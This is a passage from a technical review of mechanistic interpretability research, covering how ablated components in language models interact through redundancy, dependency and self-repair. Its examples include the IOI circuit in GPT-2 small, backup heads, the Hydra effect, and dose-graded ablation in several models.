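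The drop from 0.74 to 0.59 is not evidence of deepening redundancy either, because pairwise interactions alone would produce a larger drop. Suppose each of the three features has a separate effect of 1. A pair ratio of 0.74 then means a pair interaction of 1.48 − 2 = −0.52. With three such pairs and no three-way interaction, the joint effect of all three features would be 3 − 1.56 = 1.44, a ratio of 0.48, which is below the observed 0.59.

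The ratio also uses absolute values, so two effects of +1 and −1 that add up to 0 give a ratio of 0 even without any interaction. Opposing effects could account for some of the 94.1%, which limits both interpretations. The paper defines a signed three-way term but bases its conclusions on the ratio. Measuring whether the layer-5 feature weakens when the layer-0 feature is zeroed would test the dependency explanation more directly.

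### Heads and neurons in a medical model

Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, studied language models trained to answer medical exam questions. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the right option minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. They looked for "anchors", MLP neurons whose output weights support the margin, then ablated attention heads and anchors separately and together. In AlphaMed-8B, removing the heads lowered the margin by 5.557 and removing the anchors lowered it by 2.071. Removing both lowered it by 5.822, less than the 7.628 sum of the separate effects, giving an interaction of −1.806.

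Shreyas and colleagues interpret a negative value as overlap between the two groups and describe the redundancy in AlphaMed-8B as pronounced. They caution that the AlphaMed-8B result is a single measurement, with no replication or estimate of variability. They do not interpret the interactions in the other five medical models, which ranged from −0.360 to +0.248.

The AlphaMed-8B result fits dependency better than redundancy. Removing the anchors lowers the margin by 2.071 when the heads are intact, but by only 5.822 − 5.557 = 0.265 when the heads are already gone. If the two groups could replace each other, removing the anchors would do more damage after the heads were gone. A simple explanation is that the heads collect information from the question and the anchors process it. The margin probably still had room to fall, because a separate experiment in the same paper implies an average intact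 margin of about 28 for this model, several times the 5.822 lost when both groups are removed.

### Noising, denoising and the bypass

Interactions also affect measurements of a single component, because its effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compare a component with its bypass, which is everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the residual stream from earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer. They prove that

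noising effect = denoising effect + bypass term

The bypass term is the output of the clean run, minus the output when only the component is clean, minus the output when only the bypass is clean, plus the output of the fully corrupted run. This is the interaction between the component and its bypass with the sign reversed, so redundancy makes it negative and dependency makes it positive.

They measured all three quantities for each head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI sentences, each paired with a corrupted version containing three unrelated names. The values below are in units of logit difference.

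| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Bypass term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | +0.544 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

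For head 9.9, the sum is 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294. For head 9.6, noising and denoising even imply opposite signs for the head's contribution. It ranks second among all 144 heads by denoising but 142nd by noising, because replacing its output in a clean run raises the logit difference.

Induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads contribute almost entirely through the bypass term. The corrupted sentences contain no repeated name for them to detect, so restoring only one of these heads has little effect. Head 10.7 also has a positive bypass term, but it harms performance. Its positive value means that it does less harm in the clean run than in the corrupted one.

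These are averages, and the effects vary widely across sentence pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than the average effect.

### Curvature and the choice of corrupted prompt

The limit on how much a component's effect can depend on its bypass follows from an exact formula. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the clean and corrupted prompts, and δ_B the change in the bypass. The component and the bypass add into the same stream, so the four runs put the stream at the four corners of a parallelogram. Let H̄ be the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, averaged over that parallelogram. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that

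bypass term = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|bypass term| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature in the parallelogram)

To apply this formula to the toy networks, let x and y each be 1 when its pathway works and 0 when it does not. BOTH computes xy, whose mixed second derivative is +1. EITHER computes x + y − xy, whose mixed derivative is −1, and SUM computes (x + y)/2, whose mixed derivative is 0. Since x and y each change by 1, these derivatives equal the bypass terms.

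Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the output of each of six IOI heads from its clean to its corrupted value, and the size of the bypass term grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The formula also explains why compiled transformers are poor test cases. Tracr, a tool that translates short programs into transformer weights, stores each variable in separate directions of the stream, so most operations have nothing to combine nonlinearly. In 99 of 129 such models, every bypass term was below 0.00001. A method for finding important components can therefore do well on these models without being tested on interactions.

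In IOI, the agreement between the noising and denoising rankings varies with the corrupted prompt because the prompt determines the sizes of δ_M and δ_B. The agreement also varies between tasks and models.

| Task and corruption | Rank correlation, GPT-2 small | Lowest reported in a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed from singular to plural or back | 0.996 | – |
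| IOI, names swapped | 0.919 | – |
| Gender bias | 0.603 | – |
| Comparing years, first year's ending replaced by 01 | 0.513 | 0.10 (GPT-2 XL) |
| IOI, three unrelated names | 0.509 | 0.15 (GPT-2 medium) |

Two rankings can agree closely and still be incomplete. When the corrupted sentence swaps the names, noising leaves all four induction heads outside the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted sentence has three unrelated names instead. A small corruption suppresses the interactions, which weakens the evidence for components that act mainly through them.

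Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives a related formula for removing components by editing weights. Khemais defines the interaction as the gap between the true effect of an edit and an estimate that treats the components as independent. For components in two different layers, the gap consists of one term for each layer and a remainder, which is again an integral of mixed second derivatives. Khemais also derives an upper limit on how strongly an attention head responds to a change at one position. The limit held at all 12 places tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but it does not yet cover a chain of several layers. Khemais found a measurable interaction in three of five versions of IOI in the same model.

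### Interactions between heads in the IOI circuit

A bypass term shows that a head interacts with something, but not which component. Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore ablated selected heads in pairs. Every S-inhibition head had a negative interaction with every duplicate-token, induction and previous-token head, 36 pairs in all. The interactions ranged from −0.004 to −0.503, the strongest being between heads 8.6 and 5.5, and each was statistically distinguishable from zero. Removing 5.5 causes a loss of 1.082 when 8.6 is intact and 0.579 when 8.6 has already been removed, as expected if the two heads act in a chain.

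All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had positive interactions. These reflect dependency rather than redundancy. Ablating negative name mover 10.7 improves the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 when S-inhibition head 8.6 is already ablated, so about half of the harm 10.7 does depends on 8.6. The bypass terms could not have distinguished dependency from redundancy, because heads 5.5 and 10.7 both have positive bypass terms.

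There were two kinds of backup heads. The table shows the effect of noising each head with the three name movers intact and with them ablated. The interaction is the difference between these two effects.

| Backup head | Bypass term | Effect, name movers intact | Effect, name movers ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
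| 9.0 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| 11.9 | +0.015 | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | +0.181 | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
| 11.2 | +0.002 | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

The first four heads in the table behave most like name movers, and their negative bypass terms suggest that they are redundant with something. Yet the effects of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 hardly change when the name movers are removed. The effects of 10.2 and 11.2 change far more, although these heads behave less like name movers, and 11.2 switches from harming performance to helping it.

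This does not contradict Wang and colleagues' original finding. They selected the backup heads by direct effect after mean-ablating the name movers, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured total effects with resampled outputs. After a knockout, a head can write the answer directly to the output even if its total effect has not grown.

### Why removing all heads does less damage than removing the circuit

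Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The smaller ablation does more damage on 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, so a few unusual sentences do not explain the result.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat the 26 circuit heads as one component and the 118 other heads as a second. Removing the circuit alone lowers the logit difference by 4.75, removing the other heads alone lowers it by 1.44, and the interaction between the two groups is −2.52. These sum to 3.67, which matches the measured drop of 3.68 from removing both, up to rounding. The other heads help produce the right answer while the circuit is working, but push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is removed. Removing them as well therefore restores about 1.08 of the logit difference.

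The values make sense when compared with the intact logit difference, which averaged 3.56 in the original IOI study. If it is similar for these sentences, ablating every head would leave the model with almost no preference between the names, which is reasonable because every head would then carry information from a sentence with different names. Ablating only the circuit would leave a difference of roughly −1.2, a preference for the repeated name. This may be because the remaining heads still register names in the sentence and "John" occurs twice, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues do not identify the heads responsible.

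The result shows a limitation of the usual test of a circuit, which ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much performance remains. That test yields the 1.44, but it does not detect the opposite effect that the same heads have when the circuit is missing.

### Two MLPs that compare years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. They found the comparison is spread over several MLPs and many neurons within each. In MLP 10, no single neuron favours all later years over all earlier ones, but the summed output of the ten most important neurons roughly does. They described the early MLPs as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1.

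A chain should have only negative interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by mean-ablating pairs of MLPs on 1,000 prompts. They measured damage as the drop in logit difference, which is the average logit of valid years minus the average logit of invalid years.

| Pair | Interaction |
|---|---|
| MLP 0 and MLP 1 | −0.286 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 2 | −0.391 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 3 | −0.361 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 2 | +0.216 |
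| MLP 1 and MLP 3 | −0.039 |
| MLP 2 and MLP 3 | +0.134 |

Removing MLP 1 worsens performance by 0.374, removing MLP 2 by 0.517, and removing both by 1.107. Once MLP 2 is gone, removing MLP 1 therefore worsens performance by 0.590, more than 1.5 times its effect in the intact model. The signs were the same with resample ablation.

MLP 1 comes before MLP 2, so components in successive layers can be redundant. Layer order alone does not determine whether components are redundant or dependent, in Geneformer or any other model. The sign of the interaction also reflects the net effect of redundancy and dependency. If MLP 2 needs part of MLP 1's output and can replace another part, the interaction is positive when replacement has the larger effect.

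### Two rows in a DNA model

DNABERT-2, a transformer trained to fill in hidden pieces of DNA, shows a much larger positive interaction. Tzanakakis and colleagues zeroed two rows of the layer-9 MLP's output matrix and measured the loss on 256 stretches of the human genome. Zeroing row 264 raised the loss by 0.0218, and zeroing row 294 raised it by 0.0064. Zeroing both raised it by 2.0400. The interaction is therefore +2.0118, nearly 99% of the joint increase, which testing each row separately would have missed.

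The pair closely resembles EITHER, although the experiment does not identify the function the two rows share. The redundancy fails only when both rows are almost completely removed. When Tzanakakis and colleagues halved the rows instead of zeroing them, the interaction was +0.0528. With constant curvature, it would have been about 0.50, a quarter of its value under full removal. A mild intervention can therefore miss an interaction that dominates under full removal.

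To see how common such interactions are, they ablated combinations of ten rows and fitted models that predict the damage. One model gave each row a fixed contribution. Another added an interaction term for each of the 45 pairs, which cuts off the Möbius expansion after pairs. They tested both models on 20 combinations left out of the fitting, using R², the share of the variation that a model explains.

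| Rows scaled to | R², rows only | R², rows and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.517 | 0.888 |
| Zero | 0.581 | 0.790 |

Including pairs reduced the average error in all 100 alternative splits of the data. The pair 264 and 294 had the largest interaction term of all 45, even though the fitting procedure treated all pairs the same way. When rows were set to zero, about a fifth of the variation remained unexplained. Larger sets may account for some of it, but so could errors in fitting so many terms.

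### The number of measurements

A network with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of components. The ten DNABERT-2 rows form 1,023 sets, and researchers could test them all. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 487,344 triplets and about 2 × 10^43 sets in total, and its 36,864 MLP neurons form 679 million pairs. Each measurement also has to be averaged over enough prompts to be reliable.

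To reduce the number of tests, researchers can test only the pairs that a hypothesis suggests, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues did with the S-inhibition heads. They can also remove one important group and rescan the remaining components, which is called conditional co-ablation. Neither method rules out interactions among untested sets. Fitting pair terms to a sample of joint ablations covers more pairs, but the number of terms still grows quadratically with the number of components.

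Bypass terms take much less compute. For each prompt pair, they require one clean run, one corrupted run and two more runs per component, for a total of 290 runs for all heads of GPT-2 small. But a component with a small bypass term can still interact strongly with a particular group. Backup head 11.2 has a bypass term of only +0.002, yet its interaction with the name movers is the largest of the eight backups.

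## Backup components and self-repair

In self-repair, later components change their output after an ablation and preserve part of the behaviour, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small do. When this happens, ablating a single component understates its contribution and doesn't show which components made up for its loss. One 2026 study attributes the compensation to dormant components that the ablation activates. Another attributes it to components that already worked against the ablated one in the intact network, so the ablation only ends their opposition.

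### Expected and observed damage

If nothing downstream reacted to an ablation, the output would change by exactly the component's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the departure from this expectation:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token. Resample ablation with unrelated text brings that contribution to about zero, so the logit should fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If it falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components depended on the head's output and now perform worse. Repair and breakage can occur together and cancel, so a score of zero does not show that later components were unaffected by the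 ablation.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report the figures needed to apply this to IOI. They zero-ablated the three name movers and summed direct effects on the logit difference before and after the ablation.

| Heads | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
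| 133 other heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |

The ablation removed a direct effect of 2.519, but the logit difference fell by only 0.284, from 2.574 to 2.290. Self-repair was therefore 2.519 − 0.284 = 2.235, or 89% of the removed direct effect. Slightly more than half of the compensation by heads came from the 133 heads outside the eight backups. These include the two negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues had already found to oppose the answer less when the name movers were removed.

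### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave self-repair its best-known name in *The Hydra Effect*, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They studied a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla language model on prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each attention layer and each MLP, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's top-ranked token with how much that logit fell under resample ablation.

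For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer did less damage than its direct effect implied. They had expected at least as much damage, since ablation can also disrupt later layers. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers, so a layer's rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on the other.

To find the source of the compensation, McGrath and colleagues recomputed every layer's direct effect after each ablation. In the examples they show, ablating one attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLPs also compensated. In the intact model they lowered the logit of the top token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and after the ablation they lowered it less. The researchers describe these examples as largely anecdotal, and across the full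 dataset they found that compensation was only partial on average.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample, so Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time on general text, using a million tokens for most models. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, because most heads matter on few tokens.

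Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across model families and sizes, but the repair was usually incomplete. For the same head, it also varied widely between tokens, from near zero to more than the head's original direct effect. In the latter case, ablating the head improved the prediction. Some heads with a substantial direct effect, such as head 14 of layer 20 in Pythia-410M, showed no clear relation between that effect and the change in the logit after ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single simple mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

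One of the mechanisms they found involves no learned component reacting at all. In Pythia, each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after the last layer's heads. Ablating those heads still produced self-repair. If S is the factor by which the normalisation divides the intact stream, and S′ the factor after the ablation, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

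When an ablation shrinks the stream, S/S′ is above 1 and the normalisation amplifies everything that remains. If the original logit is 10, the ratio is 1.02 and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so self-repair is 0.19. Measuring a logit difference instead of a single logit reduces this contribution, because the amplified quantity is smaller, but does not eliminate it.

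Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for a head in Pythia-160M that they chose because it shows the effect well. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. Another part comes from a small number of MLP neurons, which vary with the prompt. These neurons normally erase some of what earlier components wrote, and they erase less after an ablation.

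### Ranking heads by how much their effect grows

None of these measurements tells a researcher where to look for backups. Gong and colleagues propose conditional co-ablation, which starts from a set S of primary components that the researcher supplies. It tests every other component u twice:

1. Ablate u in the intact model and record the change in all logits.
2. Ablate S and store the resulting logits.
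3. Ablate S and u together, and record the change relative to step 2.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

The result is the growth of u's effect once S is missing. For a vector v of logit changes, with p_i the intact model's probability for token i and v̄ the average change weighted by those probabilities,

size(v) = Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)², averaged over prompts

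Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, so the measure gives this change a size of zero. Changes to tokens that the model considers very unlikely count very little. The measure can be computed without a correct answer, but it doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, so a component that does more harm after another is removed can rank as high as one that helps more.

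The intact model alone may not contain enough information to find a backup. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small network. Let q be 1 if the primary path works and 0 if it does not, and let b be the activation of a backup, which is 1 on every prompt. The output is

q + (1 − q) × b

In the EITHER network, the output is 1 whenever q is 1, regardless of b. Silencing b then has no effect, and the gradient with respect to b is zero. Suppose another component, n, also has an activation of 1 but has no connection to the output. While q is 1, b and n have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so every score computed from those quantities must rank them equally. When q is 0, silencing b changes the output from 1 to 0, but silencing n still has no effect.

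The proof covers only information about one component at a time, so it doesn't rule out finding b by comparing its activity or weights with those of the primary path.

By the Möbius expansion, the vector difference between the changes in steps 3 and 1 equals the sum of all interaction terms that link u to one or more members of S. With three name movers in S, there are three pairwise terms, three three-way terms and one four-way term, and conditional co-ablation measures only their sum. For the 141 other heads of GPT-2 small, it takes 283 runs per prompt besides the intact run, compared with 567 to measure only the pairwise terms.

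### Recovering the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues ranked those 141 heads and checked how high the eight documented backups ranked. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. All eight backups are in layers 9 to 11, and a method could score well just by ranking late heads higher, so Gong and colleagues also ranked the heads in those layers separately. These figures come from the latest version of the paper, and earlier versions give different values for the baselines and for the incompleteness score discussed below.

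| Heads ranked by | AUC, all layers | AUC, layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 | 0.691 |
| Best gradient method, intact model | 0.665 | 0.739 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 | – |
| Correlated activity with the name movers, intact model | 0.93 | 0.776 |
| Growth (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 | 0.909 |
| Change in direct effect on the logit difference | 0.971 | 0.887 |

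Correlated activity is the correlation between the sizes of two heads' outputs. It almost matches growth over the whole model, so comparing components can reveal a lot without any intervention. But much of its success comes from giving late heads higher scores, and within layers 9 to 11 it falls well behind. The last row resembles the method that Wang and colleagues originally used to identify the backups, so its lead is unsurprising.

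The top of the ranking is less accurate than the AUC of 0.941 suggests. A few false candidates near the top barely lower the AUC, because they are a small share of the 133 heads, out of 141, that are not documented backups. Only four of the eight highest-ranked heads are documented backups. The other four may be backups that the original study missed, or heads whose effect grew for some other reason.

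A stricter control tested whether removing any heads that cause comparable damage would expose the same backup heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, effect on task performance and size of the change in the output. Removing these sets identified the backups with an AUC of only about 0.40. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not on how much the output changes.

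The backup labels remain a weakness because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues built a second reference set without removing any heads. They looked for heads that attend to the indirect object and copy names but contribute little in the intact model, and found five, three of which were documented backups. Growth identified these five heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

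### Joint damage and frozen backups

Removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28, removing the eight backups lowers it by 0.30, and removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30. The effects of removing each head alone sum to only 0.67. Treating the name movers and the backups as two components gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, which is strong redundancy. Removing the backups lowers the logit difference by 1.02 when the name movers are already gone, compared with 0.30 when they are intact.

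Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' reaction produces the repair by ablating the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by another 0.57. The drop was about half the gain in the backups' direct effect, perhaps because other components compensated in turn. Freezing the eight heads with the most growth lowered the logit difference by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation.

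The freezing test measures how much repair depends on a head changing its output. It does not identify backups, because a head can contribute to repair either by adding support for the answer or by withdrawing opposition to it. The eight heads that the best gradient method ranked highest include no documented backup, yet freezing them caused a loss of 1.36. Heads that normally oppose the answer could produce such a loss, because freezing them keeps their opposition at full strength after the name movers are removed.

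The backups also matter for judging whether a circuit is complete. Gong and colleagues define incompleteness as the difference between how the full model and the circuit, with all other heads mean-ablated, respond to losing the name movers. The difference was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.30 with the documented backups and 0.24 with the eight heads whose effects grew most. It was smallest, at 0.18, with the eight heads that had the largest effects after the removal, although only one of them is a documented backup. A circuit can therefore reproduce the size of the model's response without containing the heads that produce it in the model.

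Evidence beyond IOI is weaker. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between growth and repair, measured by freezing single heads, was positive in 11 of 12 tests (four groups of primary heads, with three sentence or sequence forms each) but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the four strongest induction heads and ten further heads chosen by growth did 6.7 times as much total damage as removing the same four and ten random heads, averaged over model families. The ratio was 6.9 when the ten were chosen by a gradient method that used only the intact model. One Qwen model dominates both averages. Conditioning had a clear advantage in IOI but not in this test, where any heads that matter for copying score well, whether or not they are backups.

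### Ablation as a dose

Comparing an intact model with an ablated one does not show how a component behaves between those two points. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the strength of the intervention. They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) whether short factual statements were true. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, a core of one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

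Let a be a core neuron's activation on the current statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. A dose λ sets the activation to

m + λ × (a − a′) / 2

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. At 0, the neuron carries no information about which of the two statements is present, and at −1 it has the partner's value.

An ordinary ablation that replaces the activation with a value v corresponds to a dose of 2(v − m)/(a − a′). Suppose a neuron is at 6 on the true statement and at 2 on the false one, so the midpoint m is 4. Zero ablation pushes the model in the same direction on both prompts, but its dose is −2 on the true statement, which overshoots a complete swap, and +2 on the false statement, which strengthens the neuron's normal signal.

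Mean ablation gives an average dose close to 0 if the reference set contains both classes equally. The dose on a single pair can still be extreme, because the formula divides by the difference between the two activations. It reached a magnitude of 5.1 in the data of Ahmad and colleagues. Resample ablation gives a dose near +1 when the replacement comes from a statement of the same class and near −1 when it comes from the opposite class. Some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw could therefore be variation in the dose rather than in the network's reaction. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on ordinary text, where prompts usually have no natural partner.

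### A straight-line response

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much selected later units supported the verdict. The units are single neurons or single directions in which a head or MLP writes, and the paper calls them all directions. To measure one, they replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, with the partner's core set to the same dose, and recorded how far the verdict's logit margin fell. Call this fall E. It is positive for a direction that supports the verdict and negative for one that opposes it. Between doses of −1 and +1, they found approximately

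E = own + slope × λ

The "own" term is the direction's contribution when the core carries no information about the class. It can differ between true and false statements, but the slope is the same for both. Directions with a negative slope are *counterweights*, which support the verdict less as the core's signal gets stronger, and those with a positive slope are *relays*, which pass the core's signal on.

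Neuron 13033 in layer 27 of the Qwen model is a strong counterweight, with an own term of about −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. At a dose of +1, its contribution on the line is −2.95, so the neuron strongly opposes the right verdict in the intact model. At a dose of 0, its contribution is −1.79. The neuron still opposes the right verdict, but by 1.16 logits less, and an ablation study would record that change as compensation.

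Of 81 directions that the core can influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio does not describe whole networks, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose output promotes or suppresses words about truth and falsity.

They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. Since the new doses lie between the old ones, any smooth curve would predict them fairly well. A quadratic through the same three points had less than a sixth of the line's squared error, so the true response bends slightly. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off, and for most directions the line no longer fits.

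The weights partly predict which directions respond. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction that the core writes aligns with the directions that each later unit reads, standardised against random units in the same layer. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The alignment does not predict the slope's sign, so it cannot distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also correlates about as strongly with the size of a direction's effect in the intact model, so it may indicate influence in general rather than slope in particular.

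Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the audited cases, and in half of them it would have changed the contribution in the wrong direction. This is compatible with the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, because the audit covers only one direction in each of three models. Its intervention also swaps a signal instead of deleting it, so there is no particular reason to expect the residual stream to shrink.

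### The IOI heads on the dose axis

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, using name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and pairs of sentences with the two names swapped. Ten heads from the published circuit and later work on it are in layers the core can affect. Seven of these heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

Head 10.7, the negative name mover that performs copy suppression, has by far the steepest slope, at −0.886. This is expected, since copy suppression lowers a name's logit in response to earlier components predicting that name. Among the reliable slopes, those of backup heads 11.2 and 10.2 are the next steepest, at −0.127 and −0.084. These two heads' total effects also changed the most when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers. Name mover 10.0, which Ahmad and colleagues left out of the core, has a slope of −0.055, so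 it too contributes more when 9.6 and 9.9 contribute less. Whether a head counts as primary or backup depends partly on which heads a researcher removes first.

The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response. Controlling head 10.7 together with the core made the response nearly straight, which suggests that 11.10 receives much of the core's signal through 10.7. Backups 10.1 and 10.6 had slopes indistinguishable from zero. But Gong and colleagues present 10.6 as an example of a dormant backup, because its direct effect rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when all three name movers are removed. These results do not contradict each other, because the measurements differ in the heads removed and in whether they include effects through later components. They do show that a head can qualify as a backup under one protocol and not under another.

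### Recruitment or release

Both accounts predict that a component's contribution rises after an ablation. They can differ in how it rises, but researchers can see this only by weakening the primary components gradually. The first three rows below give idealised contributions for different kinds of component, in arbitrary units. The last row gives measurements from Gong and colleagues, who scaled down the outputs of the three name movers and recorded the average damage from ablating one of the eight backups.

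| Name movers' output kept | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch that turns on below half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional backup | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Released opponent | −1 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Average IOI backup, in logits | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

The measured contribution rises by 0.014 or 0.015 at every step. This rules out a threshold at which the heads all switch on together, and it agrees with the straight lines Ahmad and colleagues reported, even though the measurements come from the paper that calls these heads dormant.

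However, a straight line is compatible with dormant backups. If q falls gradually from 1 to 0 in the small network from the proof, the backup's effect is 1 − q, as in the proportional row of the table. This effect is zero in the intact network and still follows a linear law with a negative slope. The starting value distinguishes the dormant backup from a released opponent, whose effect starts below zero.

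By that test, neither description fits the average IOI backup well. It already helps a little in the intact model and helps about twice as much after ablation. Its negative slope technically makes it a counterweight, but "opposition" is misleading because it supports the answer throughout. Head 10.7 and the Qwen neuron fit the account of release, since both work against the right answer in the intact model. Head 11.2 combines the two patterns, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw it switch from harming the answer to helping it once the name movers were removed. Repair in IOI thus seems to include both growing support and shrinking opposition, and the data don't establish that a single mechanism explains all of it.

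The graded experiments average over many prompts, so they can't rule out that each head switches on abruptly at a threshold that differs between prompts. Averaging such abrupt changes could still produce a straight line. The fits by Ahmad and colleagues have the same limitation, since they use averages over several hundred pairs. Dose curves for single heads on single prompts would show whether the change is abrupt or gradual. Ahmad and colleagues also state that their results don't rule out components that activate only under ablation.

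The response was sharper in Tzanakakis and colleagues' DNA model. When they halved its two redundant rows, the interaction was about a tenth of what proportional backups would produce.

If backup components change their contributions in proportion to the size of a disturbance, researchers can find them by disturbing the intact model slightly, without pushing the network into states it never normally reaches. This method will miss any backups that respond only when another component is almost completely removed.

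So far, graded tests cover indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and true-or-false judgements in four larger models, always at a single answer position. No one has run such a test on the unselected text that Rushing and Nanda used, where self-repair looked noisiest.

### Self-repair without training for it

Some networks learn to tolerate missing parts because their training removes parts at random, a technique called dropout. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without any form of dropout, so its training did not directly reward it for continuing to work after an ablation.

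The final normalisation explains part of self-repair. It rescales whatever remains in the residual stream after a component is removed, and it would do so even in a network with random weights.

Counterweights need no special explanation if they are useful in the intact network. Copy suppression, for example, corrects excessive copying by earlier components. When an ablation removes the copying, the correction also shrinks, and this is measured as repair. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the same directions respond in the base versions of their four models, so the response does not come from instruction tuning.

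Proportional backups could arise because components work better on some prompts than on others. Doses between −1 and +1 are within the range of values the core takes on real statements. Training therefore includes many prompts on which an important signal is weak, and on those prompts a later component that contributes more would reduce the loss. Rushing and Nanda discuss a related idea, iterative inference, which they call speculative. In this account, each layer refines a running guess at the next token, so a layer that corrects the remaining error would do more when earlier layers have done less.

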